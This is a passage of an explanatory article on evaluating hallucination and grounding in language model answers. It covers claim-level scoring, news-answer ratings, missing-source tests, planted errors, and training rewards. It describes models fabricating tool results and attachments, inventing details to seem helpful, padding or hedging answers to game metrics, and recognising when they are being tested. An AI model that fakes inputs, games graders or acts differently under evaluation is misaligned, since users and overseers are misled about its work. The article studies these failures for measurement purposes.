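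The total score doesn't distinguish omissions from inventions, because a point lost for an invented detail cancels a point earned for a supported one. Suppose a task has five criteria, all of which need a check. A response with three supported details and two invented ones scores (3 − 2) / 5, or 20 percent. A cautious response that meets only the hurdle criterion, with a supported claim, also scores 20 percent. The shopper would have to discover two wrong details in the first response but fill four gaps in the second.

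The separate pass rate for grounding checks is more useful. GPT-5.1 passed 70.8 percent of its grounding checks. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 38.0 percent, although it met about 66 percent of all criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 passed grounding checks 12 percentage points more often than it met criteria overall. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* suggests that models that score much lower on grounding checks than overall, such as Gemini, are probably inventing details to seem helpful.

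Links that the checker couldn't open may also explain part of Gemini's low rate. Fan and colleagues left Gemini with web search out of HalluHard because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. If Mercor's tools had the same trouble, some of Gemini's failures would mean only that the checker never loaded the page, though a link that doesn't open is still a fault for a shopper. Mercor does convert each developer's links into a common format, and it reports only a small number of errors caused by the variety of websites.

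As in the legal study, the grounding check applies only to content that has already passed another test. A price over the limit scores 0 whether the model invented it or copied it correctly. A failed check also doesn't show whether the shop's page gave a different price or no price. An any-failure rule applies within this criterion, so if a response recommends three laptops and one price lacks support, the whole criterion scores −1.

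### Accuracy and sourcing in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC avoided this problem by rating every answer separately for accuracy and sourcing. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news. They used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. For each of five criteria, they chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know".

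For the sourcing criterion, journalists judged whether the source the assistant provided supported the claims in the answer. They found significant sourcing issues in 31 percent of answers and significant accuracy issues in 20 percent. The other three criteria were context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own slant to a broadcaster's reporting. Across all five criteria, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue.

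These totals limit how much the two problems overlap. The shares of answers with accuracy issues and with sourcing issues add up to 51 percent, but only 45 percent of answers had any issue at all, so at least 6 percent must have had both. At most 20 percent could have had both, so at least 11 percent of all answers had a significant sourcing problem without a significant accuracy problem. Those answers may resemble Answer B, the largely unsupported one about George Harrison, but the sourcing criterion also covers other faults, such as giving no source or naming one that the reader can't trace.

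The results by assistant show how much one product can affect the total. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing issue | Any significant issue | Significant issues, but none with sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% | 22% |

Perplexity and Copilot did equally well on sourcing, but Copilot had more answers with other significant problems. Gemini may have had other problems in far more than 4 percent of its answers, because that figure excludes answers with a sourcing issue, which were most of them. In one answer about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini attributed its information to Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of it. The Radio France segment was also satire, which Gemini presented as fact.

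The two ratings partly overlap because the accuracy category includes direct quotes that do not match their source, so an invented quotation counts as both inaccurate and poorly sourced. The ratings also apply to whole answers, and each journalist judges what counts as "significant". The ratings are therefore better evidence of whether an answer would mislead a news audience than of how many of its claims lack support.

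The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared.

### How the designs label the two Harrison answers

The two George Harrison answers show which of these designs report false claims separately from missing support. Answer A has one wrong date, and Answer B has eight claims without evidence. The table assumes that Answer A cites the Wikipedia paragraph for each sentence, and it lists Answer B twice, once with the same citations and once with none. It leaves out the shopping benchmark because that benchmark's scores depend on the criteria written for each task.

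| Design | Answer A | Answer B with citations | Answer B without citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tools | Incorrect, so hallucinated | Misgrounded, so hallucinated | Ungrounded, so incomplete |
| HalluHard | 1 of 10 claims fails on content | 8 of 10 claims fail on content | Nothing to check |
| Memory systems | One contradicted claim | No contradictions, 2 of 10 claims supported | Same as with citations |
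| News answers | Accuracy and sourcing issues | Sourcing issue only | Sourcing issue only |

The legal study's labels separate all three answers, but its totals put Answer A and the cited version of Answer B in the same category. HalluHard measures how much of an answer fails, but it would count eight contradicted claims the same way as eight without evidence. The news ratings distinguish a false answer from a poorly sourced one but don't measure the extent of the problem. The memory study's labels are the most informative for this purpose because they cover every claim, cited or not, and separate contradiction from the other failures. But the study reports contradiction rates only by answer and support rates mainly by claim, so readers can't compare the two directly.

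### A report with four numbers

An evaluator who has labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence can report both failures at both levels. That takes four numbers:

1. The share of claims that the source set contradicts.
2. The share of claims for which it has no evidence.
3. The share of answers with at least one contradicted claim.
4. The share of answers that are largely unsupported, meaning no evidence for more than half the claims and none contradicted.

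Suppose a model writes six answers. A and B are the two Harrison answers, and C is the shorter Harrison answer with its original split into five claims. The other three are invented.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Contradicted | No evidence | Any contradiction | Largely unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | No | Yes |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
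| D | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| E | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Yes | No |
| F | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Total | 50 | 29 | 5 | 16 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The report for this model would read:

| | Contradicted | No evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 10% | 32% |
| Share of answers | 50% (any contradiction) | 17% (largely unsupported) |

A conventional claim-level score would count 42 percent of claims as unsupported, and an any-failure rule would fail five of the six answers. Neither figure would show that contradicted claims are less common than claims without evidence but appear in half of the answers. Most of the claims without evidence are in answers B and E.

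Answer E is awkward. It has no evidence for six of its ten claims, but its one contradicted claim keeps it out of the fourth number. This can make a better model look worse. Suppose the developer adds a filter that deletes every contradicted claim and changes nothing else. A, E and F lose five claims between them, leaving 45 in total, and the report changes as follows:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
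|---|---|---|
| Claims contradicted | 10% | 0% |
| Claims without evidence | 32% | 36% |
| Answers with any contradiction | 50% | 0% |
| Answers largely unsupported | 17% | 33% |

No answer has become worse. The share of claims without evidence rises only because there are fewer claims, and Answer E now counts as largely unsupported because it no longer contains a contradicted claim. To keep readers from concluding that the answers got worse, an evaluator can also report how many answers have both a contradiction and no evidence for more than half their claims. Only E meets both conditions before the filter, and no answer does afterwards, so the number of answers in which most claims lack evidence stays at two.

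Readers also need to know the source set, how many claims each answer had, and how the evaluator treated refusals and uncited claims. If refusals count as answers without failures, a model can improve both answer-level numbers by refusing more often. The evaluator could report the refusal rate separately and calculate the four numbers from the remaining answers.

Six answers are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to evaluate a model. If 5 percent of a model's answers are largely unsupported, it takes about 450 answers to estimate that share to within 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, even with a perfect judge. The legal study had 202 questions and the memory study checked 240, so neither would have been large enough to measure a failure this rare that precisely.

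## Removing the source to see whether the model still answers

An evaluator can avoid checking claims by removing the material an answer depends on. If a user asks about a chart and the chart is missing, any detailed description of it is ungrounded, so the evaluator only has to count the answers that describe it anyway. This also works with a document the user forgot to attach, a search tool that returns errors, or a question about something that doesn't exist.

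### Why no claim needs checking

An empty source set can neither support nor contradict anything. Every claim that should have come from the missing source therefore lacks evidence, and an answer that consists mostly of such claims is largely unsupported by design. The evaluator needs one verdict per answer, and the result is a response-level rate:

> failure rate = answers that proceed as if nothing were missing / all answers

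Suppose a user asks, "According to the attached biography, how old was George Harrison when his first solo album came out?" but attaches nothing.

| Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| There is no attachment. Could you send it again? | Pass |
| I can't see an attachment, but from memory he was 25. | Pass |
| According to the biography, he was 25. | Fail |

The failing reply gives the right age but attributes it to a biography the model never received. A judge still has to distinguish this reply from the one that attributes the age to the model's memory, but that is much easier than comparing ten claims with a document.

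### Missing images and broken tools

OpenAI reports these tests under "deception" in the GPT-5 system card, because an answer about a missing image misrepresents what the model did. One test uses chart questions from the CharXiv benchmark with all the images removed. Another gives the model a browsing task with broken tools. A third, AbstentionBench, measures how often the model correctly declines to answer questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer.

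| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tools broken: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| AbstentionBench: recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The improvement on the first two tests is very large, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar tasks. During that training, OpenAI removed important content from user requests, disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, the model improved by only 9 percentage points and still missed almost half the cases in which it should have declined. The tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the model learned to handle missing inputs better than it learned to recognize unanswerable questions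 in general.

OpenAI used a simpler test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

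These ratios show progress between generations but not how common the failure is. A tenfold drop could be from 50 percent to 5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions its products normally include to discourage this behaviour, so failures are probably rarer in those products.

### Missing-input tests of the Claude models

Anthropic calls this failure "input hallucination". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no tool for the job is connected. In the other, some context is missing. The prompt may contain an unfilled template placeholder, name an attachment that isn't there, or refer to an earlier conversation that never happened.

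Anthropic found that earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if a database or command line had responded. Mythos Preview consistently stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

The published figures are almost certainly the shares of responses that did not hallucinate, although the chart's caption calls them hallucination rates. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings, yet its figures are higher than those of earlier models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card, also treats the figures as shares without hallucinations and gives the earlier models' best results. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a news article, instead describes figures for Mythos Preview and the newer Opus 4.7 as hallucination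 rates of around 90 percent.

| Model | Tool missing: no hallucination | Context missing: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

On this reading, Mythos Preview proceeded without the tool in about 15 percent of cases and without the context in about 6 percent. Its 2-point lead over Opus 4.7 on missing context could easily be due to chance if both models answered the same 500 prompts.

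The prompts also favour some models over others. Anthropic selected them because Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them, and warns that this inflates Opus 4.6's rate. Other models may not fail on the same prompts, and might have done worse on prompts selected for their own hallucinations.

Anthropic's later cards give this test less prominence. The honesty and hallucination sections of the cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no separate part on missing inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 instead covers the behaviour in an automated audit, and reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. In this kind of audit, one model sets up varied scenarios and another scores the conversations. This covers more situations than a fixed set of prompts, but the scenarios differ between runs, so failure rates are harder to reproduce.

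### Questions about things that do not exist

An evaluator can also ask about something that no source could cover, such as the imaginary bookshop in *HalluLens*, and again doesn't need to check individual claims.

Anthropic asks about each invented concept both directly ("Does X exist?") and with a question that assumes it exists ("How is X typically applied?"). The model counts as dishonest if it rejects the concept when asked directly but treats it as real when the question assumes it exists. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview was honest in 80 percent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 76 percent. A model that accepts the concept both times isn't counted as dishonest, even though its explanation is just as ungrounded. The score therefore measures inconsistency and could miss some ungrounded answers.

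A more basic question is whether models treat invented subjects in the same way as real ones they know little about. Fan and colleagues tested this in a side experiment to HalluHard, their benchmark of long, cited answers. They wrote 350 short questions on art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, they used the same question templates for two kinds of item:

- Invented items, such as an artwork called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by an artist who does not exist.
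- Niche items, such as the painting "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, or a real paper with six citations.

Models abstained more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has no consistent trace in the training data, while a niche item often has a faint one. That faint trace gives the model some chance of guessing correctly, and training may have rewarded it for trying. *HalluLens* had also found that models can often tell when something does not exist.

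A low failure rate on invented subjects is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid inventing details when it has little information about a real subject. A question to ChatGPT about a local painter falls in the niche condition, where the invented-item test would probably make the model look safer than it is. A high failure rate is more informative, because a model that confidently describes an imaginary bookshop will probably also invent details about obscure real ones.

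Switching from invented items to niche ones would make the test more realistic, but the test would lose its main advantage, because the evaluator would have to find the correct answer and compare the model's answer with it. One compromise is to ask about an invented detail of a real subject, such as a nonexistent painting by the artist Karmakar. The training data would contain some trace of the artist, but any description of the painting would still be ungrounded.

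Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers, so a good result on short questions about invented things may not carry over to a long report. They also found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

Evaluators also have to be sure that the subject doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues describe one of their history questions, about the archivist of a place called Port-Lys in 1564, as "extremely obscure or fabricated". An evaluator who isn't certain which it is can't automatically count a definite answer as a failure. An invented paper title can also become real if someone later publishes a paper with that title.

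### Planting one error in a sound answer

Removing the source creates answers with no grounding at all. An evaluator can create the other failure, an isolated false claim, by changing one claim in a sound answer. The evaluator then knows where the error is and can test whether a detector finds it.

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, built such a dataset from answers to factual questions and summaries of dialogues, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. GPT-4o inserted one error into each text, and two native speakers of the language checked the result. The errors are of three types. Here they are applied to the sentence "George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968":

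| Type | Altered text | Verdict against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | His first solo album was *All Things Must Pass*. | Contradicted |
| Relation | The album came out in November 1970. | Contradicted |
| Sentence | He recorded part of it in Bombay. | No evidence |

The dataset thus covers both contradictions and missing evidence, though never more than one error at a time. Abdaljalil and colleagues then gave 14 models the original and the altered text and asked which type of error had been inserted. GPT-4o did best, but it had planted the errors itself. The English results for GPT-4.1, which came second, are a fairer guide:

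| Type of error | Answers to questions | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| Relation | 85.1% | 77.3% |
| Sentence | 72.8% | 65.9% |

All 14 models did worst on added sentences, in every language and on both tasks. This fits the earlier finding that judges often rate claims as supported when there is no evidence for them. But the test differs from real detection because the models knew that every text contained an error and could find it by comparing the two versions. With three choices, guessing would score about 33 percent. Some of the mistakes on added sentences may come from overlap between the categories, since a new sentence often introduces a new name or relationship and a model could reasonably choose one of those labels. The results don't show how often a detector would notice an added sentence if it had only the source for comparison.

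### Using both methods to test a detector

A detector that separates the two failures should give different results for a planted contradiction and a missing source. An evaluator could check this by running the detector on several versions of the same material. The table uses Answer A with its release date corrected, so that the Wikipedia paragraph supports all ten claims.

| Version | Contradicted | No evidence |
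|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer, original paragraph | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Release date changed to 1970 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentence about Bombay added | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Corrected answer, paragraph replaced by one on an unrelated subject | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The detector passes if it reports roughly these counts. The answer in the last version is the same as in the first, so a detector that relied on how plausible the text sounds would give both the same score. A detector that returns one probability, like those trained on RAGTruth, could flag all three faulty versions but not tell them apart.

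Replacing the source would also expose false contradictions, like those GPT-5 reported in the *VISTA* comparison, because any contradiction reported after the replacement would be false.

This test checks only the detector. To check the answering model as well, the evaluator would remove the paragraph before the model answers and see whether the detector classifies the new answers as largely unsupported. These answers would be more like real failures, but the evaluator would not know in advance exactly how many unsupported claims they contain.

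Several studies have done part of this. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the evidence for single claims and found that their judges still gave some definite verdicts. *Halluverse-M3* plants errors but never removes a source. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, come closer because they try to provoke, in separate runs, both intrinsic hallucinations (here, errors of interpretation or reasoning) and extrinsic ones (additions that the source does not support). In each run, a model repeatedly edits a prompt that contains source material until the target model's answer gets worse. One common edit cuts source content, shortening the prompt by at least a fifth.

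About three quarters of the runs against Mistral 7B ended in a strong hallucination, whichever type the run was meant to produce. But the judge scored each answer only for that type, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge would have distinguished the two types, which the paired test is meant to check.

Lee and colleagues warn that edited prompts need checking because an edit can change the task or remove information needed to answer it. A source-removal test removes information deliberately, but such a loss is a flaw in a test of how well a model uses its source. They identified 219 edited prompts that passed checks for answerability and preservation of the source. Responses to 89 of these (41 percent) contained unsupported claims, so missing information didn't cause all the failures.

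They also gave 200 of the edited prompts to five models. Each model scored at least 80 out of 100 for severity on 107 to 114 of them, so the set was about equally hard for all five. But the rank correlations between models' scores on individual prompts were only 0.04 to 0.19. This supports the concern that prompts chosen because one model fails on them, as Anthropic's were, may not make another model fail.

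### Correct answers from memory

A model can still answer from what it learned in training after a source is removed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent correctly and 40 percent incorrectly without web access. If a search tool failed on questions like these, more than half the answers might still be right. An accuracy test would give those correct answers full credit, but a broken-tool test would fail them unless the model disclosed that the search had failed.

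Whether a correct answer without the source counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. If the evaluator wants to know whether users can trust a model's account of where its answer came from, a correct answer that doesn't mention the broken tool is still a failure. If the aim is to find invented content, correct answers from memory are false alarms. An evaluator can reduce them by using facts that exist only in the missing source, as Bronder did with artificial values in tables. The exact values in a chart are also hard to recall, so o3's result on missing images is stronger evidence of invention than its result on broken browsing tools.

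### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better because it has recognized that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. So far, Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour.

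How often GPT-6 Astra shows signs of evaluation awareness varies widely with the setting. In simulated coding sessions based on its employees' past work, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage at maximum reasoning effort, the figure was 50.6 percent. Neither figure for Astra comes from the broken-search test.

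Models may be less likely to recognize missing-input tests than elaborate scenarios, because people really do forget attachments and search tools really do fail. Evaluators can check whether recognition affects the results by excluding runs in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this for serious misbehaviour in the coding sessions, Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, from 53 to 57 percent fewer flags. This method misses runs in which the model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

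A completely missing source is also the easiest case to notice. In ordinary use, a search more often returns a page on the right subject that lacks the detail the user asked for. The model may then be more likely to make up that detail, because it has related material to work from. An evaluator could test this by deleting from the document only the sentence that contains the answer.

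## How length, vagueness and training distort the scores

When developers use a grounding score to choose or train models, a model can score higher without giving readers better-supported information. Each edit below lowers the failure rate of Answer B, the mostly unsupported answer about George Harrison.

| Edit | Example | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer B as written | 8 of 10 (80%) |
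| Say less | Keep only the claims about the Beatles and *Wonderwall Music* | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Be vague | "Came from Liverpool" becomes "was English", the two song titles become "wrote songs", and HandMade Films becomes "produced films" | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Repeat trivial facts | Add ten statements such as "George Harrison was a musician" and "He played the guitar" | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Cite only the safest claims | Cite the paragraph for the two supported claims and nothing for the rest | 0 of 2 (0%), if only cited claims count |

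The shortened answer is better grounded but tells the reader very little. The padded answer still contains all eight unsupported claims, but they now make up less than half of the total, so the answer no longer counts as largely unsupported.

Counting uncited claims separately would expose selective citation, including in HalluHard, without penalising answers for leaving common knowledge uncited. The other three edits are harder to counter.

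### Recall at K and F1@K

Precision, the share of claims that have support, favours short answers. Many evaluations therefore combine it with recall, which measures how much of a complete answer the model supplied. Nobody can list everything a good answer might contain, so evaluators set a quota of *K* supported claims instead. For an answer with *n* claims, *S* of them supported, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give these formulas:

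> precision = *S* / *n*
>
> recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If no claim has support, F1@K is zero. The choice of *K* can decide which of two answers wins:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Long | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The short answer scores higher if *K* is below 14, and the long one scores higher if *K* is above 14. At *K* = 32, the long answer scores much higher, even though it has 16 unsupported claims and the short one has only one.

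F1@K discourages short answers partly by rewarding guesses. Below the quota, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*n* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At *K* = 32, the short answer would gain on average from any guess with more than a 21 percent chance of being supported.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* applies a quota of 32 to long answers from *HalluLens*, and for one of its tests treats any answer that scores below 0.5 as an error. Under that rule, an answer with ten claims counts as an error even if the sources support all ten, because it scores 20/42, or 0.48.

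VERISCORE sets *K* to the median number of claims extracted for each dataset, so the quota reflects how much models tend to write rather than how much a reader needs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. This avoids the quota, but readers must then decide how many unsupported claims they would accept in exchange for more supported ones.

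### Disqualifying evasive answers

FACTS Grounding fails an answer for a single ungrounded claim, and it also filters out vague answers. Suppose a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports every word, but the reply leaves out the costs, locations and effects on wildlife the user wanted to know about. The benchmark's judges therefore also check whether answers address the request, and fail those that don't.

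In the first version, the filter removed an answer only if all three judges agreed. Average scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 85.8 to 82.9 percent and from first place to second.

Evasive answers may have been more common than such a small drop suggests. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 labelled answers. Their table of error rates doesn't define the "positive" class, but the small effect on scores makes sense only if "positive" means evasive. On that reading, the three judges missed 63, 74 and 81 percent of evasive answers. Since all three had to agree that an answer was evasive, the filter would have caught at most 19 percent, and the true share of evasive answers could be five times the share it removed.

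The judges saw the request and the answer but not the document, so they couldn't tell which details the answer had left out. Showing them the document made them miss even more. Cheng and colleagues kept the filter in the second version but publish only the scores after filtering, so its current effect is unknown.

### Does sampling five claims make models comparable?

HalluHard judges at most five randomly chosen claims from each answer in its legal, research and medical domains. Fan and colleagues accept that a model can improve its accuracy by making fewer, less informative claims. They argue that drawing a fixed number of claims from every answer reduces this problem and keeps models comparable.

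Checking a fixed-size random sample of claims from each answer doesn't remove the advantage a model gains by saying less. Suppose one model makes five safe claims, all supported, and another makes the same five plus 15 more specific ones, eight of which fail. The second answer's failure rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. A random sample of five of its claims will contain two failures on average, which is also 40 percent, while the first model's rate stays at zero. Sampling does reduce the amount of checking and stop long answers from dominating the total.

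The number of sampled claims also varies, because the judge considers only claims with citations and some answers have fewer than five of these. The table shows results for legal questions at different levels of reasoning effort. Each level had 300 answers, so at most 1,500 claims could be sampled per level.

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% |
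| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% |

At low effort, at least 64 of Opus 4.5's answers must have had fewer than five cited claims. Neither model got a lower rate by making fewer claims, although the change in reasoning effort could have hidden such an advantage. But Fan and colleagues observe that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities for hallucination. If so, a detailed model will look worse than a brief one even after sampling. Publishing the number of supported claims per answer next to the rate would let readers see the difference in detail.

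### Filtering trivial claims and scoring completeness

A method called Core counters padding by removing trivial and repeated claims before scoring. If it worked perfectly on the padded Harrison answer, it would delete the ten added statements and return the failure rate to 80 percent.

It is hard to decide which claims are trivial. A Beatles fan already knows that Harrison was the band's lead guitarist, but that may be the most useful fact in the answer for someone who has never heard of him. If the filter deleted that claim too, the rate would rise to 8 out of 9, or 89 percent. A filter also can't detect what an answer left out.

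GAMUT, a 2026 benchmark, scores each answer against a rubric of what a complete answer should contain. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues created 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A language model researched each question and drafted its rubric, which people then revised. The rubrics contain 15 checks on average, in three levels of importance that usually carry 60, 30 and 10 percent of the score.

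The rubrics allow for questions with many good answers. If a user asks which dishes contain an ingredient and there are seven good examples, one important check might require any two of them, and seven less important checks would each give credit for one dish. A judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The score for each level of importance is:

> (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

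An answer scores 0.60 if it meets six of ten checks and omits the other four, but only 0.33 if it meets eight and contradicts two. Contradictions therefore lower the score more than omissions do.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7 percent. It missed 29 percent of the checks and contradicted 4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45.3 versus 52.1 percent) but scored slightly higher overall, partly because it contradicted less than half as many. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same ranking of all 14 models.

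Unlike precision, GAMUT penalizes omissions but not invented additions. In the example with seven dishes, an eighth dish doesn't change the score, even if the model made it up. An answer could meet every check and add ten invented claims without losing points. The rubric score therefore measures omissions well, but it needs a claim-level rate next to it to show how much of the answer lacks support.

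For answers about images, FACTS Multimodal, another part of Google's benchmark suite, separately reports the share that cover the essential facts and the share that contain no contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68.4 against 59.9 percent of answers), but fewer of its answers were free of contradictions (57.3 against 64.7 percent). Unsupported additions that contradict nothing pass both checks, so these rates can also miss them.

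### Training on supported claims

Training can teach a model to pad or shorten its answers without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with the highest rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward:

> reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *W*

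*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims, so the first term is roughly precision. The second term rewards detail. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The weights λ and μ control how much the last two terms matter.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

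| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained with rewards for precision and detail reached the highest precision of any version, 74.5 percent, but its answers were the least popular. It had learned to add general statements that were true but not very relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a relevance term to the reward largely fixed this, unless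 the weight on detail was high.

None of these rewards reduced the number of supported claims, although an earlier training step did. When the model learned to imitate the most precise of its own sample answers, precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

VERISCORE provided both the training reward and the final measurements, although training and evaluation used different models to extract and check claims. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the trained model learning to write claims that VERISCORE counts as supported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not have people check the results.

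### Rewarding the absence of contradiction

The VERISCORE reward falls when a claim lacks evidence, even if no source contradicts it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead tests a reward that is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions explicitly allow information that the pages don't contain.

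If the Harrison paragraph replaced the web pages, Answer B would earn the full reward even though eight of its claims lack evidence. Answer A would earn nothing because of its one wrong date.

Training removed most of the unsupported content. In biographies by Qwen3 8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). The model probably can't predict which of its doubtful claims a web page will contradict, so leaving them out is the safest option.

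About five claims per biography still lacked support after training. The published results don't separate contradicted claims from claims without evidence, so we can't tell how many of the five the reward would not have penalized. The pressure to leave out doubtful claims also depends on having pages that could contradict them. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded training questions with fewer than three retrieved pages, so the experiment is weak evidence about obscure subjects, where pages are least likely to contradict an invented detail.

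Saying "I don't know" contradicts nothing either, so it also earned the full reward. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2 percent of the time, and its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent. When told to guess instead, it got 20.6 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

Length was harder to control. The training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, its answers were still shorter than the original model's, but a judge rated them about as highly. In a variant that rewarded the share of claims that were not contradicted, the model drifted toward correct but less relevant statements.

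Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for covering a checklist of verified facts. They collect the facts from the untrained model's own answers, then remove duplicates and unimportant items. One part of the reward measures precision, but only over the checklist:

> checklist precision = facts stated correctly / (facts stated correctly + facts contradicted)

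An answer with four correct checklist facts and 20 invented claims about other matters would have perfect checklist precision. To catch such inventions, Li and colleagues added a small model that scores every claim in the answer for truthfulness. They trained it on supported and refuted claims but left out those without enough evidence, so it is uncertain how well the model handles such claims. They report that training with rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall, while their own reward balanced the two better.

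### The same rewards measured with F1@K

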